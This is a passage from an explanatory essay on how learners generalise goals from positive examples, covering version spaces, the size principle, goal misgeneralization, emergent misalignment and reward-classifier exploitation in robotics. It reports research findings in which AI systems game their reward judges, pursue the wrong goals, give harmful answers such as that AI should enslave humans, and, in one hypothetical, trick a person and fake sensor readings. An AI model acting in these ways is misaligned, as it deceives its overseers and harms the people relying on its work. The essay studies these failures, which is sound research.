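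The simplest general method uses the version space. If all the remaining hypotheses imply the same answer, the learner gives that answer; otherwise, it asks the person. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. With the 82 burrito hypotheses, the limit is 81. After the three items in the table, only four hypotheses remain, so the learner can ask at most three more questions.

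Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular customer, the troublemaker, is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two people are. With 20 regulars, an owner who memorised the outcome for each possible group might have to ask about more than a million groups. An owner who eliminated hypotheses would ask at most 379 times, because there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker.

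But the number of questions can still be enormous. Suppose burritos have n yes-or-no properties and each hypothesis is a list of required values. Li and colleagues note that the number of questions a KWIK learner may need grows like 2<sup>n/2</sup>, which is around a million for 40 properties. The learner often learns little from a "no". If a burrito differs from the good ones in ten ways, "no" means only that at least one of the ten matters.

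A learner that uses the smallest consistent hypothesis, and so answers "no" whenever it is unsure, makes at most n + 1 mistakes on the same task if someone corrects each one. For 40 properties, that is 41 mistakes. All of them are false refusals, and each correction removes at least one condition that wasn't required. For a system that makes things, this seems much better than asking a million questions, although someone has to notice the refusals to correct them. KWIK gives false refusals and false acceptances equal weight, and most of its questions go towards avoiding false refusals, which are less harmful.

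People also give inconsistent answers, so the learner needs more of them. Li and colleagues' formula requires about 738 answers about a single burrito to estimate what share of people would accept it, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence.

### Unambiguously positive cases

Taylor and colleagues suggest using such methods to define a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. They illustrate ambiguity with an old story about a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned only to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness would treat a bright photograph of an American tank as ambiguous and ask about it.

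On the burrito table, the unambiguous cases are hot tortillas without toxin, whatever the filling. If "unambiguous" means that every remaining hypothesis accepts the item, the unambiguous items are always the intersection of the hypotheses in the version space. When the hypothesis space is closed under intersection, this set is the smallest consistent hypothesis. An averaging learner with a cutoff of exactly 1 would accept the same items.

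How well the definition works therefore depends on the hypothesis space. If the learner considered every possible subset of the 16 kinds of burrito, it would start with 65,536 hypotheses and still have 8,192 after the three examples. For any kind it hadn't seen, exactly half of these would include it, so the learner would have to ask about every kind except the three in the examples. It can generalize only because its hypothesis space leaves out most of these subsets.

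But leaving concepts out can also make the learner wrongly certain. For example, a learner whose table had no column for toxin would never ask about it. Li and colleagues list the case where the true concept is missing as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues mention a later version of KWIK that handles some such cases, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even for simple linear rules. They add that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple hypothesis spaces.

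Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each item and ensures that the set contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. When an item is ambiguous, the set often has to contain both "yes" and "no". This guarantee doesn't require the true concept to be in a hypothesis space, but new items must be much like a random continuation of the old ones. Being right 95% of the time also isn't enough if even one poisoned burrito is unacceptable.

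### Letting the learner choose its questions

A learner that can make up its own questions often needs far fewer than a KWIK learner, which can't choose the items it sees. If the concept is a list of required values and the learner has one good burrito with 40 yes-or-no properties, it can change one property at a time and ask whether the result still counts. The property matters only if the answer is no, so forty questions identify the concept exactly. On the burrito table, two are enough: "Does a cold one count?" and "Does a poisoned one count?"

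This addresses the original complaint about negative examples, that users have to think of each danger first. Here the learner asks about toxin unprompted because toxin is one of the properties. The users only have to answer correctly, although Taylor and colleagues warn that people may find strange cases hard to judge. The method also depends heavily on the form of the concept. If two additives are each harmless alone but poisonous together, the learner will ask about each separately, get "yes" both times, and then accept a burrito that contains both.

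*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies what such questions can achieve in general. It revisits a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, which is close to what a designer of narrow goals would want. The learner sees random positive examples and can ask whether any item it chooses belongs to the concept. It may reject a small share of the items that belong, but it must not accept any that don't. The number of examples and questions must also stay manageable as the number of properties grows.

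A learner that can ask questions can learn some concepts that positive examples alone can't teach. Suppose a burrito is acceptable if a weighted sum of its salt and chilli stays below some limit. On a graph, the acceptable burritos all lie on one side of a straight line. The burritos accepted by every rule that fits the examples are those inside a rubber band stretched around the examples. If the good burritos in the source happen to lie on a circle, the band runs straight between neighbouring examples, so every new point on the circle falls outside it. A learner that accepts only burritos inside the band will keep refusing good ones, however many examples it has seen.

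Hanneke and colleagues solve this with triangles. At each corner of the rubber band, the learner extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle enclosing all the examples. They show that at least one of these triangles lies entirely on the acceptable side of the true line. To find one, the learner asks about the three corners of each triangle in turn. If all three are acceptable, so is everything between them, because any straight line that cuts into a triangle separates at least one corner from the others. Triangles are also simple enough that one containing many random examples will contain most new ones.

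Their general result is that a concept is learnable in this model exactly when a short series of questions can always "certify" the examples, meaning that the learner can deduce from the answers that all the examples belong, even if it forgets having been told so. For lists of required values, the examples can do this by themselves. With 40 properties, at most 41 well-chosen burritos can certify any number of others.

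They also prove that some very simple concepts can't be learned, even with questions. Suppose the only possibilities are "everything counts" and "everything counts except one particular kind of item", where a kind is a combination of properties. The learner can't safely accept any kind it hasn't seen or asked about, because that kind could be the exception, and with 30 yes-or-no properties there are over a billion kinds. The same problem arises with points systems, in which each property adds or subtracts points and an item needs a certain total, because such a system can exclude any single kind and accept all the others.

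For the burrito problem, this means that if the danger could be any one strange combination that nobody has thought of, no learner can guarantee that it will never accept a dangerous burrito and still accept a reasonable share of new ones. To do better, the learner has to assume that dangers follow some pattern, or settle for a low probability of false acceptance instead of a guarantee.

### The same table under the size principle

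The size principle provides that kind of probability. Suppose the four hypotheses consistent with the burrito table are equally probable at first, and the good examples are drawn at random from the true concept. If the learner counts each of the 16 kinds once, "tortilla" has eight members, "tortilla, hot" and "tortilla, no toxin" have four each, and "tortilla, hot, no toxin" has two. After n good examples, the probability that the concept includes a hot poisoned burrito is 1/(2<sup>n</sup> + 1). The table compares the three methods after two good examples and after seven.

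| New item | Smallest consistent hypothesis | Learner that asks | Size principle, 2 examples | Size principle, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortilla, hot, no toxin | accepts | accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Tortilla, cold, no toxin | refuses | asks | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Tortilla, hot, toxin | refuses | asks | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Tortilla, cold, toxin | refuses | asks | 0.04 | 0.00006 |
| Pita, hot, no toxin | refuses | refuses | 0 | 0 |

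With a cutoff of 0.99, the size principle leads to the same decisions as the smallest consistent hypothesis, even after two examples. The learner would make these decisions without the size principle too, because under weak sampling the probabilities for the cold burrito and the poisoned one would each stay at 0.5, far below the cutoff, however many examples it saw. In this small case, the user is protected by the strict cutoff and a prior that gives real weight to "no toxin".

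The size principle affects how many questions a learner needs to ask. After two examples, a learner that asked about anything with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 would ask about both cold burritos and poisoned ones. After seven, it would refuse both without asking. That saves the user time and is right about the poisoned burritos, but it is wrong about the cold ones if temperature doesn't matter. Because all the examples were hot and free of toxin, the learner needs a question, a further example or prior knowledge to distinguish the two cases.

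The choice of measure makes the difference worse. Suppose the learner measures size by what restaurants sell, and restaurants sell equal numbers of hot and cold burritos but almost never a poisoned one. After seven examples, the probability that the goal includes cold burritos still drops to 0.008, while the probability that it includes poisoned ones stays near 0.5. The learner would then ask about the poison and refuse the cold burrito, which is a sensible use of questions.

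All of these methods rely on an explicit set of hypotheses that the learner can check for disagreement, which a language model doesn't have. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning to make models better at recognising what they can and can't do. A network that learned a goal from examples and asked when unsure would need the related ability to recognise when its examples leave open whether something counts. For example, it might judge correctly whether it can make a burrito but fail to notice that its examples don't settle whether a poisoned burrito counts.

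## Whether trained networks prefer the smaller goal

Training adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the examples. The network doesn't usually keep a list of hypotheses and compare them. If a broad goal and a narrow one give the same loss, which one the network learns depends on its biases, such as which features it learns most easily. Training contains something like the size principle only if accepting more things increases the loss, as it does under some training objectives but not others.

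### Two ways to train on the same four numbers

A classifier learns to predict a label for each item, and its loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct label. Suppose its examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, all labelled "yes". "Powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers" each predict "yes" with certainty for all four, so each has a loss of zero. Adding some odd numbers labelled "no" would rule out "all numbers" but wouldn't separate the other two.

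A generative model learns to predict the items themselves, as a language model does with text. Its total probability is fixed, so a rule that accepts more numbers gives each number less probability. The table compares the two losses on the four examples, assuming each rule gives equal probability to every number it accepts.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Classifier's loss | Generative model's loss |
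|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 0 | 8 bits |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0 | 11.2 bits |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0 | 22.6 bits |
| All numbers | 100 | 0 | 26.6 bits |

The generative loss is the size principle expressed in bits. It is just over 11 bits lower for "powers of two" than for "even numbers", which corresponds to the same factor of 2,600 in likelihood as before.

But the bare list has the lowest loss. The loss includes no prior, so a large enough generative network can memorise its examples. Developers usually guard against this by checking the loss on examples they held back. If one of these is 32, the list fails because it gives 32 no probability. Many developers also train on the average loss per example plus a fixed penalty for large weights. The penalty works somewhat like a prior, but averaging removes part of the size principle. A Bayesian learner adds up the evidence,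 so forty examples can outweigh a prior that four could not. With an average loss and a fixed penalty, forty examples count no more against the penalty than four.

Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, compared generative and discriminative learners on a made-up language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in a correct order and six times in another order that was marked as wrong. It never appeared in the third order, which was usually correct for the other verbs. A standard classifier predicted that this missing combination was correct, while a generative model predicted that it was wrong because a correct combination should have appeared by then.

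In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) gave 22 people the same information in one of two ways. Some heard an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who never did, and they overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination of verb and word order. Others guessed whether each sentence was correct and then found out, and most of them accepted it. The people who heard the adult also wrongly rejected correct sentences more often. When a verb had two correct orders, they accepted these only 68% and 72% of the time, while the other group always accepted them. Hsu and Griffiths describe this as the difference between strong and weak sampling.

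Developers can also build a classifier by training one generative model on the items labelled "yes" and another on those labelled "no", then choosing the label whose model makes a new item more probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports the best results so far on five tests in which new items differed from the training items. Ordinary classifiers often rely on a single feature that happens to separate the labels, whereas a generative model has to account for all of an item's features.

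This could help with burritos, since the "yes" model would have to predict the toxin level and would assign a very low probability to a high one. But if none of the rejected objects contained toxin either, the "no" model would do the same. The classifier would then be comparing two tiny probabilities, and its output could be either "yes" or "no".

### Preferences, imitation and prompts

A reward model is a network that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers train the system to get high scores. They usually train the reward model on pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other, with a loss that depends on the difference between the two scores. Suppose people prefer 16 to 7 and 8 to 23. A model that gives high scores only to powers of two can have the same loss as one that gives them to all even numbers. The loss has no term that favors the smaller set, so an output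 unlike any in the pairs, such as a poisoned burrito, gets whatever score the network's inductive biases produce.

Imitation penalises a network for predicting too broadly, but only over actions. A network that learns to predict what a person will do in a given situation must divide its probability among the possible actions, so its loss rises if it expects too many of them. It doesn't have to predict the situation, so if the person only ever cooks in one kitchen, expecting the same behaviour everywhere doesn't raise the network's loss.

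A system can also use a person's actions to infer a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a popular model for this, in which the probability of a course of action is proportional to e<sup>R</sup>, where R is its reward under the goal. Suppose there are 100 possible actions, and a goal gives a reward of r to N of them and zero to the rest. The probability of any one rewarded action is then

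e<sup>r</sup> / (N e<sup>r</sup> + 100 − N)

If r is very large, this probability is about 1/N, and the size principle follows. If r is zero, it is 1/100 whatever the goal. If e<sup>r</sup> is 10, the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 130, compared with 2,600 when r is very large. A narrow goal therefore gains more when the person pursues it more reliably. But the person must have been able to take any of the 100 actions. For example, if a cook has no toxin in the kitchen, leaving it out provides no evidence about toxin.

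A language model given examples in a prompt has already been trained to predict text, which is a generative task. Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated number games, and it learned to follow the size principle. This kind of training can therefore teach a network the principle, but training on ordinary text may not.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested a related question using items with two features, only one of which determined the label. In burrito terms, the examples would be a poisoned pita and a safe pita, both labelled "no", and a safe tortilla labelled "yes". The test item would be a poisoned tortilla. A learner that uses the simplest rule considers only the wrapper and answers "yes". The poisoned tortilla shares one feature with the poisoned pita and one with the safe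 tortilla, so a learner that compares whole items answers "yes" half the time.

Small transformers followed the simple rule completely when they learned the labels through training, but gave the two answers equally often when the examples were in the prompt. With examples in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion hardly did. The same examples can therefore teach a broader goal through training than through a prompt, at least in small models. The difference came from how many features the models used, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they compared the sizes of concepts.

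### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Langosco and colleagues showed what can happen when two goals earn the same reward throughout training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

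Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The agent's success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels. But a program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, just by running into the coin. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

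Langosco and colleagues also found two different wrong goals inside one agent. Its "actor" chose the moves, while its "critic" estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin didn't discernibly change them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were still highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Both parts had learned from the same rewards, so their different biases probably led to the different goals.

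A size term would not have made the coin the learned goal. Suppose a level has 100 places where the agent can be and 100 where the coin can be, which makes 10,000 combinations. "The agent is at the coin" covers 100 of them, and so does "the agent is at the right-hand end", so the size principle favours neither over the other, however many examples there are. "The agent is at the coin and at the right-hand end" covers only one combination, so the size principle favours it over either one by a factor of 100 per example. When the coin is in the middle of the level, the agent cannot satisfy this goal. An agent that stopped or asked for help would be safer than one that ran past the coin, but it still wouldn't have learned the intended goal.

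Even that preference disappears if size means the share of training levels a goal covers. The coin was always at the end in those levels, so all three goals cover the same situations.

The agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. A learner that eliminates hypotheses would reject "go to the end" after seeing a single coin elsewhere, just as it would reject "dogs" after hearing one toucan called a "fep". Networks respond less predictably. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese in larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large, although this no longer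 always led to the cheese.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. "Yellow things" and "diagonal lines" both fit the training, and neither contains the other. Which is smaller depends on how many yellow things and diagonal lines are counted, so a size term would have steered the agent to the line only if its measure favoured shape over colour.

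Some wrong goals aren't broader versions of the right one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including many it couldn't use. It had learned to pursue a means to the goal, and penalising broad concepts doesn't address that.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

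Language models can learn something too broad even when every example comes from one narrow task. In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a result that their team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw.

The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. But on a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave harmful answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful answers to these questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They describe it as diffuse harmful behaviour and not as the pursuit of a goal, so it is only indirect evidence about learned goals.

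The size principle would have predicted a much narrower lesson. Suppose there are ten equally common topics, and the examples are random draws from all the cases in which the model should give a harmful answer. Each coding example is ten times as probable under "harmful answers about code" as under "harmful answers about everything". Together, 6,000 such examples would be 10<sup>6,000</sup> times as probable under the narrow lesson.

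The usual loss in such experiments doesn't include this evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) followed Betley and colleagues' settings and calculated the loss only on the model's answers, not the users' questions. The model therefore didn't have to predict that every question would be about code. A model that gave harmful answers on every topic could predict the insecure code just as well as one that gave them only about code. The loss penalises a model for expecting too many kinds of answer to one question, but not for extending a behaviour to new topics. The classifier wasn't penalised for that either.

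Which of the two lessons a network learns then depends on its biases, which seem to favour the broad one. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to learn than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues had already produced broad misalignment, at rates of up to 40%, by training networks on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations.

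Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow examples fell. They also tried several schedules for how fast the model learned from risky financial advice. None made the model learn the advice equally well while being clearly less misaligned elsewhere. They ran this test on only one model with one set of examples, so other methods could still find a narrow solution.

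### Examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that resembles Bayesian inference. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training on text. On their account, fine-tuning then shifts it toward the kind of character who would give the answers in the training examples. Someone who secretly puts flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so a model trained to do this becomes more malicious in general.

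On this account, more examples needn't narrow what a network learns. Suppose characters who are malicious about everything are initially 20 times as probable as those who are malicious only about code, and both would write the same insecure code. After 6,000 examples, a helpful character is much less probable, but the odds between the two malicious ones are still 20 to 1. This is weak Bayes, with a prior that happens to favour the larger hypothesis.

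The explanation also fits a control experiment. Training GPT-4o on the same code didn't make it broadly misaligned when the users in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. A helpful character would also have written that code, so it wasn't evidence of malice. A designer could therefore limit what a model learns by changing what its training examples imply, without changing the answers in them.

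However, the control has not worked in every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights. After training on plain insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. In the first training step, the plain version pushed the model slightly further toward harmful answers than the educational version did, as the explanation implies, but this difference didn't appear in the finished models' answers.

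Nadaf also spread a fixed number of bad examples over four topics instead of one. This produced more broad misalignment, even after accounting for the effects of combining four separately trained models and of training on varied harmless data. Like the broadening from varied animals in the word experiments, this isn't evidence for a size term.

Nadaf then looked for a cause inside the model. Before any fine-tuning, the model represented the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one similarly in all four topics. Blocking this shared representation throughout fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random one of the same size had no effect. The shared representation helps explain why the lesson spreads, but blocking it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

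How a prompt presents its examples can also matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model the same eight pieces of bad advice either as answers to imitate or as documents to consult. On a broad set of questions, the model gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time with the documents, and about 30 percentage points more often with the answers to imitate. Several other models showed no such difference. The result resembles Hsu and Griffiths's experiment, where people drew different conclusions from the same sentences, but it concerns whether the model copies a behaviour at all, not how narrowly the model defines that behaviour.

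### Other explanations

Researchers still disagree about the cause of this broad generalization. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again. If such damage explains much of the effect, the model hasn't inferred a broad concept from its examples, and a comparison with Bayesian learning is misleading.

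In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so the explanations can't be compared directly. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. "Harmful answers about everything" is therefore too simple a description of what these models learn, and the earlier two-hypothesis calculation leaves out most of the possibilities.

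A designer could penalize the broad lesson by mixing in good answers on other topics. For a learner that eliminates hypotheses, one such answer would rule out "harmful answers about everything". Networks seem to need more than one. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, so mixing in more than 25% good examples prevented it. Later studies have conflicting results on whether mixing works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the conflict to the standard test, because lengthening its questions substantially changes how misaligned a model appears.

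## What happens when a system optimises within the learned concept

A concept that works well for judging burritos can fail when a system uses it to design them. Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts one strange object in a million. Someone who uses it to check the burritos at a few restaurants will probably never see a mistake. But a program that tries a billion strange designs will find about a thousand that the recogniser wrongly accepts. If any of them is cheaper than a real burrito, or scores higher, the program will choose it.

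Taylor and colleagues describe this problem for a system that makes whatever its classifier accepts most confidently. The classifier learned from ordinary negative examples. During a search, the negative examples that matter are strange objects that the classifier scores highly, and these rarely appear in training data. Developers can add some of them with the correct labels and retrain the classifier, but many classifiers, including the neural networks of 2016, still gave high scores to others afterwards.

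### Where the search ends up

The result depends on what the system is looking for. In the formula for ranges, anything within the range of the examples has a generalization probability of 1, so a system that maximises this probability stays within that range. A system that looks for the cheapest item with a probability above some cutoff will move away from the examples, in whichever direction lowers the price, until the probability drops to the cutoff.

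An optimiser tends to push variables that its objective omits to extreme values. Russell warned of this in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), comparing the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. If the learner doesn't measure toxin, nothing constrains either kind of system to keep it low.

Variables that the learner does measure are also unconstrained within the range of the examples, because the probability is 1 everywhere in it. Any other preference, such as for low cost, can then determine their values. Suppose one example burrito contains a lot of additive A and no B, and another contains a lot of B and no A. A burrito with a lot of both is within both ranges, so it gets a probability of 1 even though no example had that combination. With 100 measurements, the box around the examples has 2<sup>100</sup> corners, and a system that minimises a simple sum of costs will go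 to one of them.

### Five examples and 100 measurements

With five examples, Tenenbaum's formula for ranges gives an item a factor of (1 + d/r)<sup>−4</sup> for each measurement. The table applies this to burritos with 100 independent measurements.

| New burrito | Generalization probability |
|---|---|
| Within the examples' range on every measurement | 1 |
| Outside by 0.25% of the range on one measurement | 0.99 |
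| Outside by the full range on one measurement | 1 in 16 |
| Outside by 5% of the range on all 100 measurements | 3 in a billion |
| Outside by 130 times the range on one measurement | 3 in a billion |

If the measurement in the third row is of toxin, that burrito could be lethal. The burrito in the fourth row is slightly unusual in every way and may be good, but its probability is about 19 million times lower. More examples with the same ranges would reduce both probabilities but never reverse their order, because the order depends only on the product of the (1 + d/r) terms.

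This happens because the formula treats the measurements as independent and doesn't account for how much harm a deviation in each one can do. A burrito slightly larger than the examples may differ from them in length, weight and dozens of other measurements, all because of its size. The formula counts each difference as separate evidence against the burrito.

A cutoff of 0.99 excludes both burritos. It allows a margin of only 0.25% of the range on a single measurement, or 0.0025% on all 100 at once, so the learner accepts almost exactly what the smallest consistent hypothesis accepts. If good burritos vary evenly and independently on every measurement, only about two in 10<sup>18</sup> new ones would fall within all 100 ranges.

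A system with very precise control could still make one of these. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a system is often much better at telling things apart than at making them. For instance, it may lack the exact shades of paint on the example screwdrivers. A designer might then lower the cutoff until the system can make something, but this would admit the burrito with the high toxin level long before the one that is slightly unusual in every way.

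### Robots trained on pictures of success

Robotics researchers have run into this problem in practice. It is hard to write a program that recognises a neatly draped cloth, so they train a classifier on pictures of successful outcomes and reward the robot for reaching states that the classifier accepts.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test in which a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. A classifier learned from 500 successful states and 500 that the robot had reached by moving randomly. After training on the classifier's scores, the robot ended up an average of 2.7 metres from the target in one version of the experiment and 3.9 metres in another.

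Their remedy, VICE, treats the successful states as samples from a probability distribution. Training raises the probability of the examples and lowers that of the states the robot currently reaches. If the robot finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state soon stops earning a high reward. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, accepting more states leaves less probability for each, as it does under the size principle. With VICE, the robot got to within about 0.6 metres.

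In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. They gave the classifier 80 pictures of success for each task. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after training.

| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
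| Robot's own states as negative examples | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions to the user | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from only ten trials per task, but the differences are large. The robot asked the user 25 to 75 questions per task, always about the recent picture that the classifier rated most likely to show success. Singh and colleagues had found that asking about the most uncertain pictures worked less well, because a robot exploits a classifier's confident mistakes, and asking only about uncertain pictures would miss them.

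A classifier can also be too strict to guide a search. *MURAL* (2021) notes that a standard classifier may give nearly zero probability to everything short of success, so the robot gets little signal about whether it is getting closer. The paper's remedy gives some reward to states unlike any the classifier has seen. This encourages the robot to explore, whereas a conservative concept should discourage it from seeking unfamiliar states.

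These remedies became standard tools. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, includes VICE and describes the same danger of states that fool the classifier.

### The judges of 2026

Researchers now often use a general vision-language model instead of training a classifier for each task. The model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how well the robot did. Such models can recognise far more than a classifier trained on 80 pictures, but robots still exploit the models' mistakes.

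Some of the judges' mistakes are simple. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that got high scores from its judge while learning to assemble a nut but never completed the task. The proposed remedy uses demonstrations of the task to improve the judge's prompt.

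*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Robots started with random movements and were trained on 40 tasks using only a judge's scores. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the judge gave high progress scores when the robot had made little progress. Both judges are 2025 models, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

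Schroeder and colleagues trained a much smaller model to judge progress, using videos that included failed and partly reversed attempts. Robots that learned from it succeeded on 24 tasks. When the researchers trained a version mostly on expert demonstrations, robots exploited it much more often, because it gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. This suggests that teaching a goal from positive examples alone is risky, at least with a network whose training doesn't penalise broad concepts. The researchers warn that robots can still exploit the model trained on the full set of videos in unfamiliar situations.

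A stricter cutoff helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge was too optimistic when it answered "yes" or "no", and so counted an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes. But the paper measured the improvement on attempts the robot had already made, and further training against the new cutoff could turn up mistakes that score above it.

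### The wrong drawer

The problem can worsen even as the success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, rewarded by a judge called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the upper drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

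Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that had achieved very little. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that also penalises the robot for departing from its earlier behaviour. Under the best policy for this objective, the new probability of each course of action is proportional to

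old probability × e<sup>r/β</sup>

where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both rise because both score far above the ordinary failures that they replace.

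This suggests a check before training, in which people label some of the robot's attempts and see whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. But it can only catch a failure that occurs in those first attempts and that somebody recognises, so a robot cook that had not yet used botulinum toxin would pass.

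They also found a remedy. After each attempt, the simulator puts back every object that the instruction didn't mention and makes new pictures for Robometer to score. The upper drawer, which was partly open from the start, then looks untouched. This lowers the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. With this change, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures were 8% before training, 24% after training on the original scores, and 11% after training on the corrected ones. The remedy depends on the simulator's record of where the drawers are, which a camera doesn't provide.

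### Concepts of causes

Many of these failures happened because the robot's reward depended on pictures rather than on the objects its designers cared about. As with photographs of burritos, a narrow concept of the observations does not prevent such failures, so the concept has to cover what causes the observations.

Taylor and colleagues consider a system that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. Its sensors are a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system could instead print a picture of a sandwich, put a stone of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data fit both "there is a sandwich" and "the sensors report a sandwich". Better sensors would make the trick harder, but a more capable system might still manage it.

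One proposal is for the system to learn a short description of each state of the world, chosen to predict what the system would observe after various actions. It would then rate each state by how close its description is to that of a state that certainly included a sandwich. A real sandwich and a printed picture of one look the same at first, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so their descriptions should differ.

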